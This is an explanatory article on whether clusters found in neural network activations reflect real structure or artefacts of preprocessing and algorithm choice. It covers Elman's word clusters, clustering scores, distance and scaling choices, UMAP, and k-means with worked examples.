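# Whether clusters in neural activations are artefacts of the algorithm: hierarchical, k-means and manual clustering compared

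## What it means to find a cluster in a network's activations

A neural network turns an input, such as a word or an image, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. The numbers that one layer's units produce for a given input form a list called an activation vector. A list of 150 numbers can be treated as a point in a space of 150 dimensions, and inputs that affect the layer in similar ways give points that lie close together. Cluster analysis sorts nearby points into groups. Researchers apply it to activations because the groups often look like categories, such as nouns and verbs, that nobody supplied to the network. Some groups reflect structure in the activations, but others result from how the researcher prepared the vectors, the choice of algorithm or the number of groups requested, and both kinds can look much the same in the final plot.

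### Elman's nouns and verbs

In the classic example, Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in a stream of short sentences. A recurrent network receives its own previous state along with each new input. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, following templates such as "human noun, verb of eating, food noun". The network received each word as a string of 30 zeros and a single 1, so no word's input resembled any other's.

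After six passes through the material, Elman froze the network and ran the words through once more, saving the activations of the 150 hidden units (the layer between input and output) at each of 27,354 positions. He averaged each word's vectors over all its occurrences and gave the resulting 29 vectors to a hierarchical clustering algorithm, which starts with single items and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until all are in one tree. Verbs ended up on one large branch and nouns on the other. The verb branch divided by whether a verb takes an object always, sometimes or never. The noun branch divided into animates and inanimates, the animates into humans and animals, and the inanimates into food, breakable things and a few others. The input codes carried no information about word class, so these groupings had to come from the order of the words.

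In a footnote, Elman warned, crediting Tony Plate, that averaging over contexts would make words of the same category cluster together even in a network that had learned nothing. This is because the hidden units carry traces of the preceding words, and words of one category tend to follow the same words. To check, Elman clustered all the individual occurrences without averaging. He reported that no occurrence of a word fell in another word's branch, and that the upper part of the tree was the same. The check is convincing for single words but weaker for larger groups, because once a word's occurrences have merged, the algorithm compares whole branches, and several common rules for doing so pool the contexts again.

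Another of Elman's tests supports Plate's warning. He replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the frozen network. In the resulting tree, "zog" took the place of "man". Elman took this as a sign that the network could place a new word by its behaviour. But the network had never been trained on "zog", so the word's position in the tree must have come from the words before it.

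Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated Elman's experiment and got a worse tree, which separated nouns and verbs poorly. Their network also predicted less accurately than Elman's (an error of 0.2 against 0.05), which may explain part of the difference. But lower accuracy can't explain why nouns and verbs separated well when they averaged the hidden-unit vectors by the word to be predicted instead of the word just read. Whether the categories showed up depended on the researcher's choice of how to average the vectors. Chater and Conkey then calculated directly from the sentences, without the network, how likely each word was to follow each other word. Clustering those probabilities produced a tree very similar to the one from the vectors averaged by the word just read.

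### The items in a clustering

Elman's study already contains two kinds of item, tokens in context and concept vectors. A token in context is an individual occurrence of a word, so "boy" at the start of a sentence and "boy" at the end have different vectors. In his full tree, these vectors mostly fell on different small branches. The 29 concept vectors are averages, one per word, which discard that variation.

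Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, ran about 210,000 tokens from news sentences through BERT, a language model from 2018, and divided the vectors of each layer into 1,000 clusters. Three annotators looked at 279 clusters from the last layer and judged 243 of them meaningful. One cluster held decimal numbers used as percentages, and its neighbour in the tree held decimal numbers used as sums of money.

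Other studies use one vector for a whole input. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (Nguyen and Kornblith, 2023) clusters images with one point per picture. Researchers can also cluster the units, describing each unit by its responses to many inputs. Or they can cluster the feature directions of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

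The meaning of a cluster depends on what was clustered. A cluster of tokens is a set of words that the layer responds to in similar ways. A cluster of units or feature directions is a set of parts of the network, so a researcher who labels it "animals" is making a different claim from one who gives that label to a set of words.

### How a cluster can mislead

Before the work on networks, the statistician Rousseeuw (1987) observed in *Silhouettes* that methods which divide data into a chosen number k of clusters "always come up with k groups, whatever the data are like". Hierarchical clustering has the same problem, because it builds a complete tree from any set of points, and cutting the tree at any height gives groups. Dalvi and colleagues set the number of clusters at 1,000 themselves, after two standard criteria for choosing it gave unreliable results, so their study does not show that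 the last layer of BERT contains 1,000 concepts.

The simplest error is to divide a continuum into clusters. Suppose a layer's activations change gradually with sentence length. An algorithm set to find four groups will split the range into four, and a person who reads examples from each group will easily name them "very short", "short", "medium" and "long". These names describe the examples correctly, but the activations have no gaps at the borders between groups, and setting the algorithm to find five groups would have put the borders elsewhere.

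In other data the centres of the groups are real and only the borders are arbitrary. In Rousseeuw's example, political science students in Belgium rated how different twelve countries seemed to them. An algorithm set to find two groups put the Western and developing countries in the first, and the communist countries and India in the second. India would have fitted the first group better, but only by a tiny margin. Moving it there would not affect the distinction between countries like the United States and Cuba. Elman likewise noted that some of his word classes lay far apart while others had "less distinct boundaries". A group can therefore have a real core even when people disagree about where a borderline word belongs, but a clear core does not show that the border is in the right place.

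The hardest case to detect is structure that is real but belongs to the data set. Elman's sentence generator used noun and verb categories, so those categories were in the sentences before any network processed them, and Chater and Conkey recovered them without a network. They concluded that Elman's network was successfully sampling the statistics of the sequences, so it had learned something. But their result shows that the tree alone can't distinguish a network with a category of nouns from one that tracks which words follow which, if there is a difference. The selection of items also limits which clusters can appear. Dalvi and colleagues removed grammatical words such as "the" and "of" before clustering, as well as words that occurred more than ten times, so a cluster of articles could not have appeared however BERT treats them.

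### Separation, recoverability and use

Researchers who write that a network "represents" a category may mean several things, and a clustering supports some of them much better than others. The weakest claim, separation, is that the category's members lie nearer to one another than to other items, with a sparser region in between. Recoverability means that someone with access to the activations can work out whether an item belongs to the category. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a flat boundary with the members on one side. Use means that later layers depend on the distinction, so that altering it in the activations alters the output.

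A probe can recover a label from activations even if they form no clusters and the network does not use the label. For example, suppose points are spread evenly over a square and labelled by whether they lie left or right of the middle. A probe recovers the label almost perfectly, although there is no gap between the two halves. If the next layer's output does not depend on horizontal position, the network does not use the label either. Tight, well-separated groups can also go unused, if the direction in which they differ has no effect on later computation.

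Nguyen and Kornblith found a milder version of the split between separation and recoverability in real networks. They trained image classifiers on broad classes, each made up of narrower subclasses whose labels the networks never received, and then looked for those subclasses by clustering. Clustering recovered the subclasses poorly when the broad classes were natural groupings, whose members look alike. The subclasses formed much clearer clusters when Nguyen and Kornblith reassigned them at random, so that each broad class mixed unrelated things. They explain that a network trained on a mixed class does best to learn separate features for each part of it. They also fitted a linear probe at every layer of one network trained on the mixed classes. Probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth while the clustering scores went up and down, so the layer with the best probe accuracy did not necessarily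 have the best clusters.

A clustering algorithm can miss information that a probe finds. A probe can pick out one useful direction and ignore the rest, whereas a clustering algorithm that uses ordinary distances counts every direction, including those in which the images differ for reasons unrelated to their class. So a failure to find a cluster is poor evidence that the information is missing. Nor does finding a cluster show that the network uses it. Elman's tree and the annotators' verdicts on BERT both describe activations. To learn whether the network relies on a grouping, researchers have to intervene on the activations and observe the output.

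### Scoring a clustering

Four scores recur in this literature. Purity, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) and adjusted mutual information (AMI) compare a clustering with another division of the same items, while the silhouette uses only the distances between items. An example from the Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of clustering* can illustrate the first three. In it, an algorithm has put 17 items from three known classes into clusters of 6, 6 and 5.

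Purity gives each cluster the label of its most common class and counts the items for which that label is right:

purity = (1/N) × Σₖ maxⱼ |ωₖ ∩ cⱼ|

Here N is the number of items, ωₖ is cluster k and cⱼ is class j. In the example, the most common classes account for 5, 4 and 3 items, so purity is 12/17, or 0.71. A purity of 1 means that no cluster mixes classes, and a low purity means that most do. Purity also reaches 1 if every item has its own cluster, so it is safe for comparing clusterings only when they have the same number of clusters. It also requires a reference labelling.

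The ARI works with pairs of items. Let T be the number of pairs that are together in both partitions, P the number together in the first, Q the number together in the second and M the number of all pairs. If the cluster sizes stay fixed and chance decides the membership, the expected value of T is E = PQ/M, and

ARI = (T − E) / (½(P + Q) − E)

In the example, T is 20, P is 40, Q is 44 and M is 136, which gives an ARI of 0.24. The unadjusted Rand index, the share of pairs on which the partitions agree, is 0.68 for the same items, mostly because any two partitions into several groups will both separate many of the same pairs. An ARI of 1 means the partitions are identical, a value of about 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less than that.

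AMI asks how much knowing an item's group in one partition narrows down its group in the other. For a partition V with groups of size bⱼ the entropy is H(V) = −Σⱼ (bⱼ/N) ln(bⱼ/N), which is large when the items are spread over many groups. The mutual information of partitions U and V is MI = H(U) + H(V) − H(U,V), where H(U,V) is the entropy of the two taken together. Subtracting the value expected by chance and rescaling gives

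AMI = (MI − E[MI]) / (½(H(U) + H(V)) − E[MI])

The AMI is read in the same way as the ARI, and the 17 items score 0.26 on it. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, showed why correcting for chance matters. They compared two independent random partitions of 100 objects. The uncorrected information score changed with the number of groups, while the corrected scores stayed within a few thousandths of zero. Romano and colleagues recommend the ARI when the reference clustering has large groups of equal size, and the AMI when its groups are uneven and some are small.

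The ARI and AMI compare any two partitions, so they can measure whether k-means and a hierarchical method agree, or whether two runs do, without a reference labelling. Nguyen and Kornblith found that networks from different training runs scored about equally well against the true subclasses but disagreed strongly with one another about which images belonged together. Agreement with a reference also depends on the labels chosen. Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as matching a part of speech if at least 90 per cent of its tokens carried that tag, and 30 per cent of the clusters passed. After they merged the tags into nine coarse ones, about half did.

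The silhouette needs no reference and no second partition, only the clusters and the distances between items. For item i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b(i) its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

A silhouette value near 1 means that an item lies much closer to its own cluster than to any other, a value of 0 that it lies between two clusters, and a value near −1 that it would fit better in another cluster. India, one of the countries Rousseeuw clustered, scored −0.04, so it lay roughly between two clusters. Researchers usually report the average over all items, but Rousseeuw warned that a high average can mislead. Seven identical points and one distant outlier average 0.88, though most people would see one group and a stray point. The score also favours compact, roughly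 round clusters, and it can be high when the data contain no clusters. Points spread evenly along a line average 0.63 when an algorithm cuts the line in the middle, nearly twice the 0.33 that Rousseeuw obtained for his countries in three groups. A silhouette therefore means little without a comparison to the score of similar data that contain no clusters.

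## Choices made before any clustering: layer, pooling, scaling and distance

A clustering algorithm works on a table with one row per item and one column per coordinate. To build this table from texts, a researcher chooses what instruction to put around each text, which layer to read and how to combine the vectors of many tokens (words or pieces of words) into one. Most researchers then adjust the table, for example by subtracting an average or reducing the number of columns, and choose a distance measure. Any of these steps can create or remove a cluster before the algorithm runs.

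### From a text to one vector

Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, measured how much the early choices matter. They took 36,308 Reddit comments that annotators had labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral, and ran them through Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. At each layer they split the comments into 28 groups with k-means, which forms groups around their averages, and computed the AMI between the groups and the labels. The best layer reached an AMI of 0.106 when the input was the comment alone, 0.171 when a prompt asked the model to name the comment's emotion in one word, and 0.135 when that prompt also listed the 28 permitted answers.

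The instruction raised the agreement by more than half, with the same network and comments. A language model's activations at one token depend on the tokens before it, so the instruction changes the vectors themselves. These clusters therefore describe how the model processes a comment when the model is about to name an emotion, and they may be absent when it processes the same comment for another purpose.

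The 0.171 came from the final position, the last token before the model begins its answer. When Iyer and colleagues instead averaged the vectors of the comment's tokens, the best AMI fell to 0.045, and averaging over the whole prompt gave 0.042. For four broad sentiment classes, the score fell from 0.129 to 0.010 and 0.003, both close to chance. This is probably because the vector at the final position reflects the answer the model is about to give, while an average mostly reflects the comment's words and topic. They ran this comparison on only one model and then used the final position for all their models, so their later scores come from a procedure chosen for its agreement with the labels.

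Averaging can also have the opposite effect. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a type of language model that compresses what it has read into a running state. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, the final states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means identical directions. Averaging over the tokens of the same sentences lowered the similarity to 0.453.

In image networks, a unit produces a grid of activations, one for each region of the picture, which the researcher has to summarise. In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) compared several summaries in an early layer of the image classifier Inception V3. When they kept each unit's maximum, pictures with an artificial white background shared a cluster with pictures that merely contained bright areas. Keeping the mean gave three separate clusters of white-background pictures,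 and keeping both the mean and the standard deviation put most of these pictures into one cluster.

The choice of layer also affects which cluster an item falls into. Bäuerle and colleagues followed a photograph of a moving van through another classifier, ResNet50, and found it first in a cluster of objects in nature, then in one of vehicles and finally in one of moving vans. A claim about an item's category in a network therefore needs to specify the layer. Reporting only the best layer can overstate the result, because the highest of many scores is partly luck. This effect is small with 36,308 comments, but it may not be with a few dozen items.

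### Euclidean and cosine distance

The Euclidean distance between two vectors u and v is the length of the straight line between them:

d(u,v) = √( Σᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ)² )

Cosine similarity compares only their directions:

cos(u,v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The cosine distance is 1 − cos(u,v). Euclidean and cosine distance can disagree about which of two points is closer to a third. In Euclidean distance, (1,0) is 1.41 from (0,1) and 9 from (10,0), so (0,1) is closer. In cosine distance, (10,0) is closer, at 0, because it points in the same direction as (1,0), while (0,1) is at 1.

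Many researchers divide each vector by its own length, so that every vector has length 1. The disagreement then disappears. Multiplying out the squared Euclidean distance gives

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ = 1 + 1 − 2 cos(u,v) = 2(1 − cos(u,v))

For unit-length vectors, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so Euclidean and cosine distance rank all pairs in the same order. An algorithm that averages distances can still give different results under the two, because averaging squared distances is not the same as averaging plain ones. A drawback of length normalisation is that it merges groups that differ only in the length of their vectors.

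### A few very large coordinates

Both distances add up contributions from all coordinates, so a coordinate with huge values can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this in four language models. They averaged each coordinate's contribution to the cosine similarity between vectors u and v, which is uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) for coordinate i, over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two layers of XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 supplied more than 99 per cent of the average similarity. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

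Large coordinates distort a clustering only if their values vary substantially. A large but nearly constant coordinate cancels out of the Euclidean distance, and it pushes all cosines towards 1 without much changing which pairs are closest. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant coordinates and checked how well the new cosine similarities predicted the original ones. In the eleventh layer of BERT, the similarities explained less than 5 per cent of the original variance after removing a single coordinate. In the last layer of GPT-2, they explained 82 per cent after removing one coordinate and 23 per cent after removing three. Euclidean distance gave similar results.

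These dominant coordinates correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that setting some other coordinates to zero changed the models' predictions more. Clustering the raw vectors could therefore separate tokens by position even if the network's output depends mainly on other coordinates.

Recent models still have very large coordinates, though their size differs greatly between model families. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that 20 of 24 models had activations that exceeded 100 and were also more than 1,000 times the median of the same vector. The largest value in Qwen3-8B was 17,664, in a vector with a median of 3.14, and the largest in the biggest Gemma 3 model tested was 696,320. Three of the four models without such activations belong to the newer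 Qwen3.5 family, where the peaks were between 122 and 956. The layer with the highest peak also varied, even within a family, so a layer that is safe to use in one model may not be safe in another.

According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), massive activations occur at a single token position and hardly change from one input to the next. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B the whole vector at that token keeps nearly the same direction and length whatever the text. If each token is a separate item in the clustering, such tokens will form a tight cluster, far from the other tokens, that has nothing to do with meaning.

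Very large values can do more harm in an average. Suppose one token in each text has a value of 17,664 in some coordinate and the other tokens have values near 3. The average is about 1,770 for a text of 10 tokens and about 890 for a text of 20, so the texts will separate by length. Leaving that token out avoids the problem. Large values probably do not explain the low scores Iyer and colleagues got from averages, because the average over the comment alone, without the start of the prompt, scored about as badly as the average over everything.

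### Centring, rescaling and removing directions

Activation vectors often share a large common component and so lie in a narrow cone. Researchers call this anisotropy and usually measure it by the average cosine similarity of random pairs. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) adds a second measure, the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. This ratio is near 1 if the vectors point in nearly the same direction and near 0 if they point evenly in all directions.

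*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) covers 21 language models with up to 14 billion parameters. At the layers where languages overlapped most, the average cosine of random pairs was between 0.86 and 0.99. With values this high, grouping all items within a cosine distance of 0.2 will put almost everything into one cluster.

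The usual remedy is centring, which means subtracting the average vector from every item. Centring does not affect Euclidean distances, because the subtracted vector cancels out, but it can change cosine distances greatly. Even then, each item may keep the same neighbours. Holmström and colleagues computed a score from each token's five nearest neighbours before and after centring, and the score changed by only 0.003 on average. A high average cosine is therefore a reason to check the neighbours, but it does not by itself show that they are wrong.

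Centring followed by length normalisation can create clusters. For example, if centred points are spread evenly along a line from −3 to 3, dividing each by its length turns every negative point into −1 and every positive point into 1, so a continuum becomes two separate groups. In activations with one dominant direction of variation, the same two steps push most items towards two opposite poles. An algorithm will then find two clusters with a high silhouette score, even if the original vectors had no gap between them.

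Standardisation, which Timkey and van Schijndel recommend, centres each coordinate and divides it by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates because of its scale. In their tests it brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of word similarity. Bäuerle and colleagues instead divided each unit by its largest absolute value, so that zero still meant a feature was absent. They rescaled because the next layer's weights can make a unit that ranges from 0 to 1 as important as one that ranges from 0 to 10. But that does not mean all units matter equally, and equal scaling gives a coordinate that carries only noise as much weight as any other.

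Equalising variance can also hide clusters. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that strict isotropy, in which the data vary equally in all directions, is incompatible with clusters. Two groups that lie far apart make the data vary more along the line between them, so evening out the variance makes differences along that line count for less in the distance. When researchers delete the directions of greatest variance as a nuisance, they may reveal a category that larger differences had hidden, or they may remove the direction that separated the groups.

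### PCA and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most and drops the rest. Researchers often keep enough directions to cover a fixed share of the variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two directions covered 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of models with huge activations there, while models without them needed hundreds.

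Holmström and colleagues show how this can erase a category. They tested a method that measures how mixed languages are in a model's activations. It keeps 98 per cent of the variance, fits one bell-shaped distribution to the tokens of each language and counts the tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own. In Qwen3-8B the share of such tokens reached 90 per cent, but the method had kept only two of 4,096 dimensions, the minimum it allows. A linear probe on those two dimensions identified the language no better than chance, while a probe on the discarded dimensions was right 96 to 99 per cent of the time. In XGLM-4.5B the same rule kept 1,702 of 2,048 dimensions, so applying one rule to two models does not guarantee that they are treated comparably.

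UMAP and the older t-SNE are used mainly to draw pictures. Both find each item's nearest neighbours and arrange the items on a plane so that neighbours stay close. The result depends heavily on which items are nearest and much less on how much nearer they are, so tiny differences in distance can become wide gaps in the picture. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) compares UMAP pictures of single-cell measurements and of an "impostor" data set whose points were all almost equally far apart, and the two looked essentially alike. Small changes to 200 equidistant points also produced very different pictures.

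Clear groups in the original space are more likely to survive projection to two dimensions. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) cites proofs that t-SNE keeps well-separated clusters apart under certain conditions, and proposes clustering the data before plotting it. The order matters because an algorithm run on UMAP's output treats gaps that UMAP introduced as if they were in the original data.

In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) clustered activations from a network that decodes radio signals. They used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that can leave items unassigned, and it assigned none of the raw activations to a cluster. After UMAP, some settings assigned every item, but the results changed erratically between layers and settings. With scaled activations and no UMAP, nearly everything fell into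 one large cluster. They concluded that the activations form a continuum ordered by how noisy the signal is, and used UMAP only for visualisation.

A cluster that appears in a UMAP plot, or that an algorithm finds after UMAP, therefore needs checking in the original space. A researcher can compute the silhouette from the original distances, or cluster the vectors without UMAP and compare the two partitions with the ARI. If the groups vanish, UMAP may have created them, or noise in the original distances may be hiding real groups. Trying several scalings, or a modest PCA reduction, can help distinguish these cases.

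### Comparing algorithms on the same data

These choices complicate any comparison between algorithms. Iyer and colleagues checked their k-means results by repeating part of the analysis with hierarchical clustering, and got less consistent results. They caution that they had also switched from Euclidean to cosine distance, so they can't say which change was responsible. The switch may matter less than it seems, because their vectors had unit length, and for such vectors the squared Euclidean distance used by k-means is twice the cosine distance. But they had also limited the sample to at most 100 comments per label, down from 12,823 for the neutral label. To attribute a difference to the algorithm, a researcher has to give both algorithms the same items, vectors and distance. Even then the result holds only for that preparation, and two algorithms that agree on averaged vectors may disagree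 on vectors from the final position.

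## How k-means divides activations

K-means is among the most common ways to group activations once they are in a table. The researcher chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm represents each group by its centroid, the average of its members.

### The objective and Lloyd's algorithm

k-means tries to place the centroids so that the items lie close to them. Arthur and Vassilvitskii (2007), in *k-means++*, write the quantity to minimise as

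φ = Σₓ minⱼ ‖x − cⱼ‖²

Here x stands for each item in turn and c₁ to cₖ are the centroids, so φ is the sum of each item's squared distance to its nearest centroid. Because the distances are squared, one item at a distance of 10 adds as much to φ as 100 items at a distance of 1.

Finding the lowest possible φ is NP-hard even for two clusters, which means that nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast for all data. In practice, researchers use Lloyd's algorithm, which improves on a starting guess:

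1. Choose k starting centroids, usually k of the items at random.
2. Assign every item to its nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the average of the items assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no item changes cluster.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can raise φ. Step 2 gives each item the smallest squared distance available. For step 3, take a set S of items with average c, and let z be any other point. Then

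Σ ‖x − z‖² = Σ ‖x − c‖² + |S| ‖c − z‖²

where |S| is the number of items. The last term is the extra cost of using z as the centre, and it disappears only if z is the average. Since φ never rises and there are finitely many ways to divide the items, the algorithm must stop. Sometimes a cluster runs out of items along the way, and *Fair Coresets and Streaming Algorithms for Fair k-Means Clustering* (2018) gives the usual remedy, which is to choose a new centre at random.

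When the algorithm stops, every item is assigned to its nearest centroid and every centroid is the average of its items. But another arrangement may also meet both conditions and have a lower φ.

### Six points on a line

In a constructed example, six items have the values A = 0, B = 2, C = 4.1, D = 6.3, E = 9 and F = 9.2, and k is 2. Because the values lie on a line, k-means assigns each item to the centroid on its side of the midpoint between the two centroids.

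Suppose the starting centroids are C and E, at 4.1 and 9. The halfway point is 6.55, so A, B, C and D form one cluster, and E and F the other. Their averages are 3.1 and 9.1, which moves the halfway point to 6.1. D, at 6.3, now switches sides. The averages become 2.03 and 8.17, with a halfway point of 5.1, and no item moves again. The result is ABC and DEF, with

φ = (2.03² + 0.03² + 2.07²) + (1.87² + 0.83² + 1.03²) ≈ 13.65

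Now suppose the starting centroids are A and D, at 0 and 6.3. The halfway point is 3.15, which gives AB and CDEF, with averages of 1 and 7.15. The new halfway point is 4.075. C lies just beyond it at 4.1, so C stays where it is and the algorithm stops with

φ = (1² + 1²) + (3.05² + 0.85² + 1.85² + 2.05²) = 19.65

Moving C to the other cluster would lower φ by 6. Lloyd's algorithm doesn't make this move because step 2 compares distances to the current centroids, and C is closer to its own (3.05) than to the other (3.1). The comparison leaves out how both centroids would shift if C moved.

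The table lists all five ways to cut the line in two.

| Split | Centroids | φ | Next step of Lloyd's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, BCDEF | 0 and 6.12 | 38.87 | B moves left |
| AB, CDEF | 1 and 7.15 | 19.65 | stops |
| ABC, DEF | 2.03 and 8.17 | 13.65 | stops |
| ABCD, EF | 3.1 and 9.1 | 22.08 | D moves right |
| ABCDE, F | 4.28 and 9.2 | 49.91 | E moves right |

K-means can start from any of 15 pairs of items. Eleven lead to the best split, and four (A with B, C or D, and B with C) lead to the clusters AB and CDEF. A researcher who ran k-means once could therefore report either split.

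The widest gap in the data is the 2.7 between D and E, but neither k-means answer divides the points there. Dividing them there gives a φ of 22.08, and the algorithm would immediately move D into E's cluster. k-means looks for a division with small squared distances, and that division need not fall at a gap. Hierarchical clustering can divide the same six points differently.

### Seeding and restarts

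Arthur and Vassilvitskii proposed k-means++ to improve the starting guess. It picks the first centroid at random from the items. It then picks each further centroid with probability proportional to an item's squared distance from the nearest centroid already chosen, so the starting centroids tend to lie far apart. They proved that the expected φ is at most 8(ln k + 2) times the lowest possible value. This guarantee is fairly weak. *Breathing K-Means* (2020) notes that the factor is about 53 for k = 100. Lloyd's algorithm usually lowers φ much further after the seeding. According to *Improved seeding strategies for k-means and k-GMM* (2025), the popular software library scikit-learn uses a greedy version that draws several candidates for each centroid and keeps the best.

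On the six points, basic k-means++ lowers the chance of ending with the clusters AB and CDEF from 27 to 19 per cent. Restarts help much more, because if a researcher runs k-means ten times from random starting pairs and keeps the result with the lowest φ, the chance of missing the best split is about two in a million.

K-means can fail in more ways when there are more clusters. In *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means*, Qian, Zhang and Chen (2020) showed that Lloyd's algorithm can stop at a poor solution even when the true groups are equally large and far apart, and k is the true number of groups. In one of their examples, three narrow groups lie around −2, 0 and 2. Two centroids can settle in the group at −2 while the third sits at 1, halfway between the other two groups. Qian, Zhang and Chen proved that if the groups are far enough apart, essentially all poor solutions have several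 centroids sharing one group and one centroid covering several groups.

A run on activations can therefore split one real category and merge two others, and the merged cluster may look like a broader category that the network has formed. *A Geometric Approach to k-means* (2022) describes how to recognise both errors when the groups are well separated. The points in a merged cluster are, on average, far from their centroid, and centroids that share a group are unusually close together.

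Restarting k-means makes a poor φ less likely, but it can't show that the clusters are real. The solution with the lowest φ may still be an artefact if the data don't fit the method's assumptions.

### What k-means assumes

The shape of the borders follows from the rule that each item goes to the nearest centroid. An item x is nearer to centroid a than to centroid b if

‖x − a‖² < ‖x − b‖²

Multiplying out both sides and cancelling ‖x‖² gives

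2 x·(b − a) < ‖b‖² − ‖a‖²

where the dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. There are no squares of x left, so the border is flat: a straight line in two dimensions and a plane in three. It crosses the line between the centroids halfway and at right angles. k-means therefore can't separate a ring of items from a compact group inside it, even if there is a wide gap between them.

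K-means puts the border halfway between two centroids however widely each group is spread, which causes errors when a wide group lies next to a narrow one. Suppose half of the items are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and the other half lie at 12. If the centroids start at the groups' averages, 5 and 12, the border starts at 8.5, and k-means assigns the wide group's items above 8.5 to the narrow group. Both centroids then move left, and the border moves with them until it settles near 7.6. By then, about a quarter of the wide group has been assigned to the narrow one.

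Qian and colleagues explain this preference by relating k-means to the Gaussian mixture, a statistical model that treats the data as a blend of bell-shaped groups. If all groups are equally common and have the same width in every direction, fitting the model becomes the same problem as minimising φ as that width shrinks to zero. k-means thus works best on compact groups of similar size and spread. The algorithm will run on any activations, but the borders it draws are right only if the activations roughly fit this description.

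Unlike HDBSCAN, k-means assigns every item to a cluster, including items that resemble nothing else in the data. Such an outlier pulls its cluster's centroid towards itself.

Researchers can't choose the number of clusters, k, by minimising φ alone, because the lowest possible φ never rises as k increases. For the six points, it is 70.08 with one cluster, 13.65 with two, 4.44 with three and 0 with six.

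### What this does to activations

If the values of a continuum, such as sentence length, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, k-means with two clusters places the centroids at 0.25 and 0.75 and the border at 0.5. This lowers φ by three-quarters compared with a single centroid, so a large fall in φ is not evidence of two groups. If the activations vary gradually in several directions, splitting them along the direction with the widest spread usually lowers φ the most. Rescaling the activations can therefore change which continuum appears as a pair of categories.

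A common category also has more influence over the centroids than a rare one, because each item adds its own term to φ. Suppose 10,000 items of a common category lie evenly between 0 and 4, and 20 items of a rare category lie at 12. Most people would see two groups, since the gap between the categories is twice the width of the common one. With k = 2, separating the categories gives a φ of about 13,300. Cutting the common category in half and grouping the rare items with the upper half gives about 4,950, which is much better because k-means minimises φ. With k = 3, the best solution cuts the common category into thirds and groups the rare items with the nearest third, so the rare items get their own cluster only at k = 4.

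A researcher who treats such clusters as categories would conclude that the network represents fine distinctions within the common category and does not represent the rare one. More than a third of the Reddit comments that Iyer and colleagues clustered were neutral, so neutral comments could have taken up several of the 28 clusters simply because they were common. Clustering concept vectors avoids this problem because each concept counts once, however often it occurs.

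Two runs of k-means can also disagree about items near a border while agreeing on the rest. In the six-point example, both answers group A with B, and D with E and F, and only C switches clusters. But the ARI between the two answers is only 0.32, because moving one item out of six affects many pairs. A low ARI on a small data set can therefore come from a few borderline items.

Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, found a related pattern in a larger data set. They used k-means to group the vocabulary of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and ran it five times for each of several values of k between 20 and 1,000. Agreement between runs fell as k rose but stayed far above chance. This could happen because more clusters mean more borders, and more items near them. But the ARI would also fall if some runs merged whole groups that others kept apart, so one would have to inspect the clusters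 to tell which happened. The study clustered the fixed vector that the model stores for each token, so the result may not hold for activations in context.

### Clustered Compositional Explanations

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, used k-means to describe single units of an image network. Earlier methods described a unit by its strongest responses, typically the top 0.5 per cent. They searched for a combination of concepts, such as "street or car", whose locations in the pictures best matched those of the responses. To describe the weaker responses as well, La Rosa and colleagues divided all of a unit's non-zero activations into five clusters and searched for the best combination of up to three concepts for each cluster.

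Each activation is a single number, like the six points on the line, so the five clusters are consecutive ranges from weak to strong. La Rosa and colleagues chose k-means because it is fast enough for large amounts of data. They also wanted clusters whose activations share a meaning, and argued that cutting at fixed percentiles could separate activations that belong to the same concept. They set k to five because, with 10 or 15 clusters, most labels were repeats and scores were slightly lower on average.

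Speed is a good reason to use k-means, but the argument about meaning is weaker. k-means receives only the strengths of the responses, not information about the pictures, so it can split a concept across ranges just as percentiles can. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend heavily on the ranges, and suggest comparing clustering algorithms in future work. The repeated labels are a reason to use no more than five clusters, but they do not show that a unit has five kinds of response.

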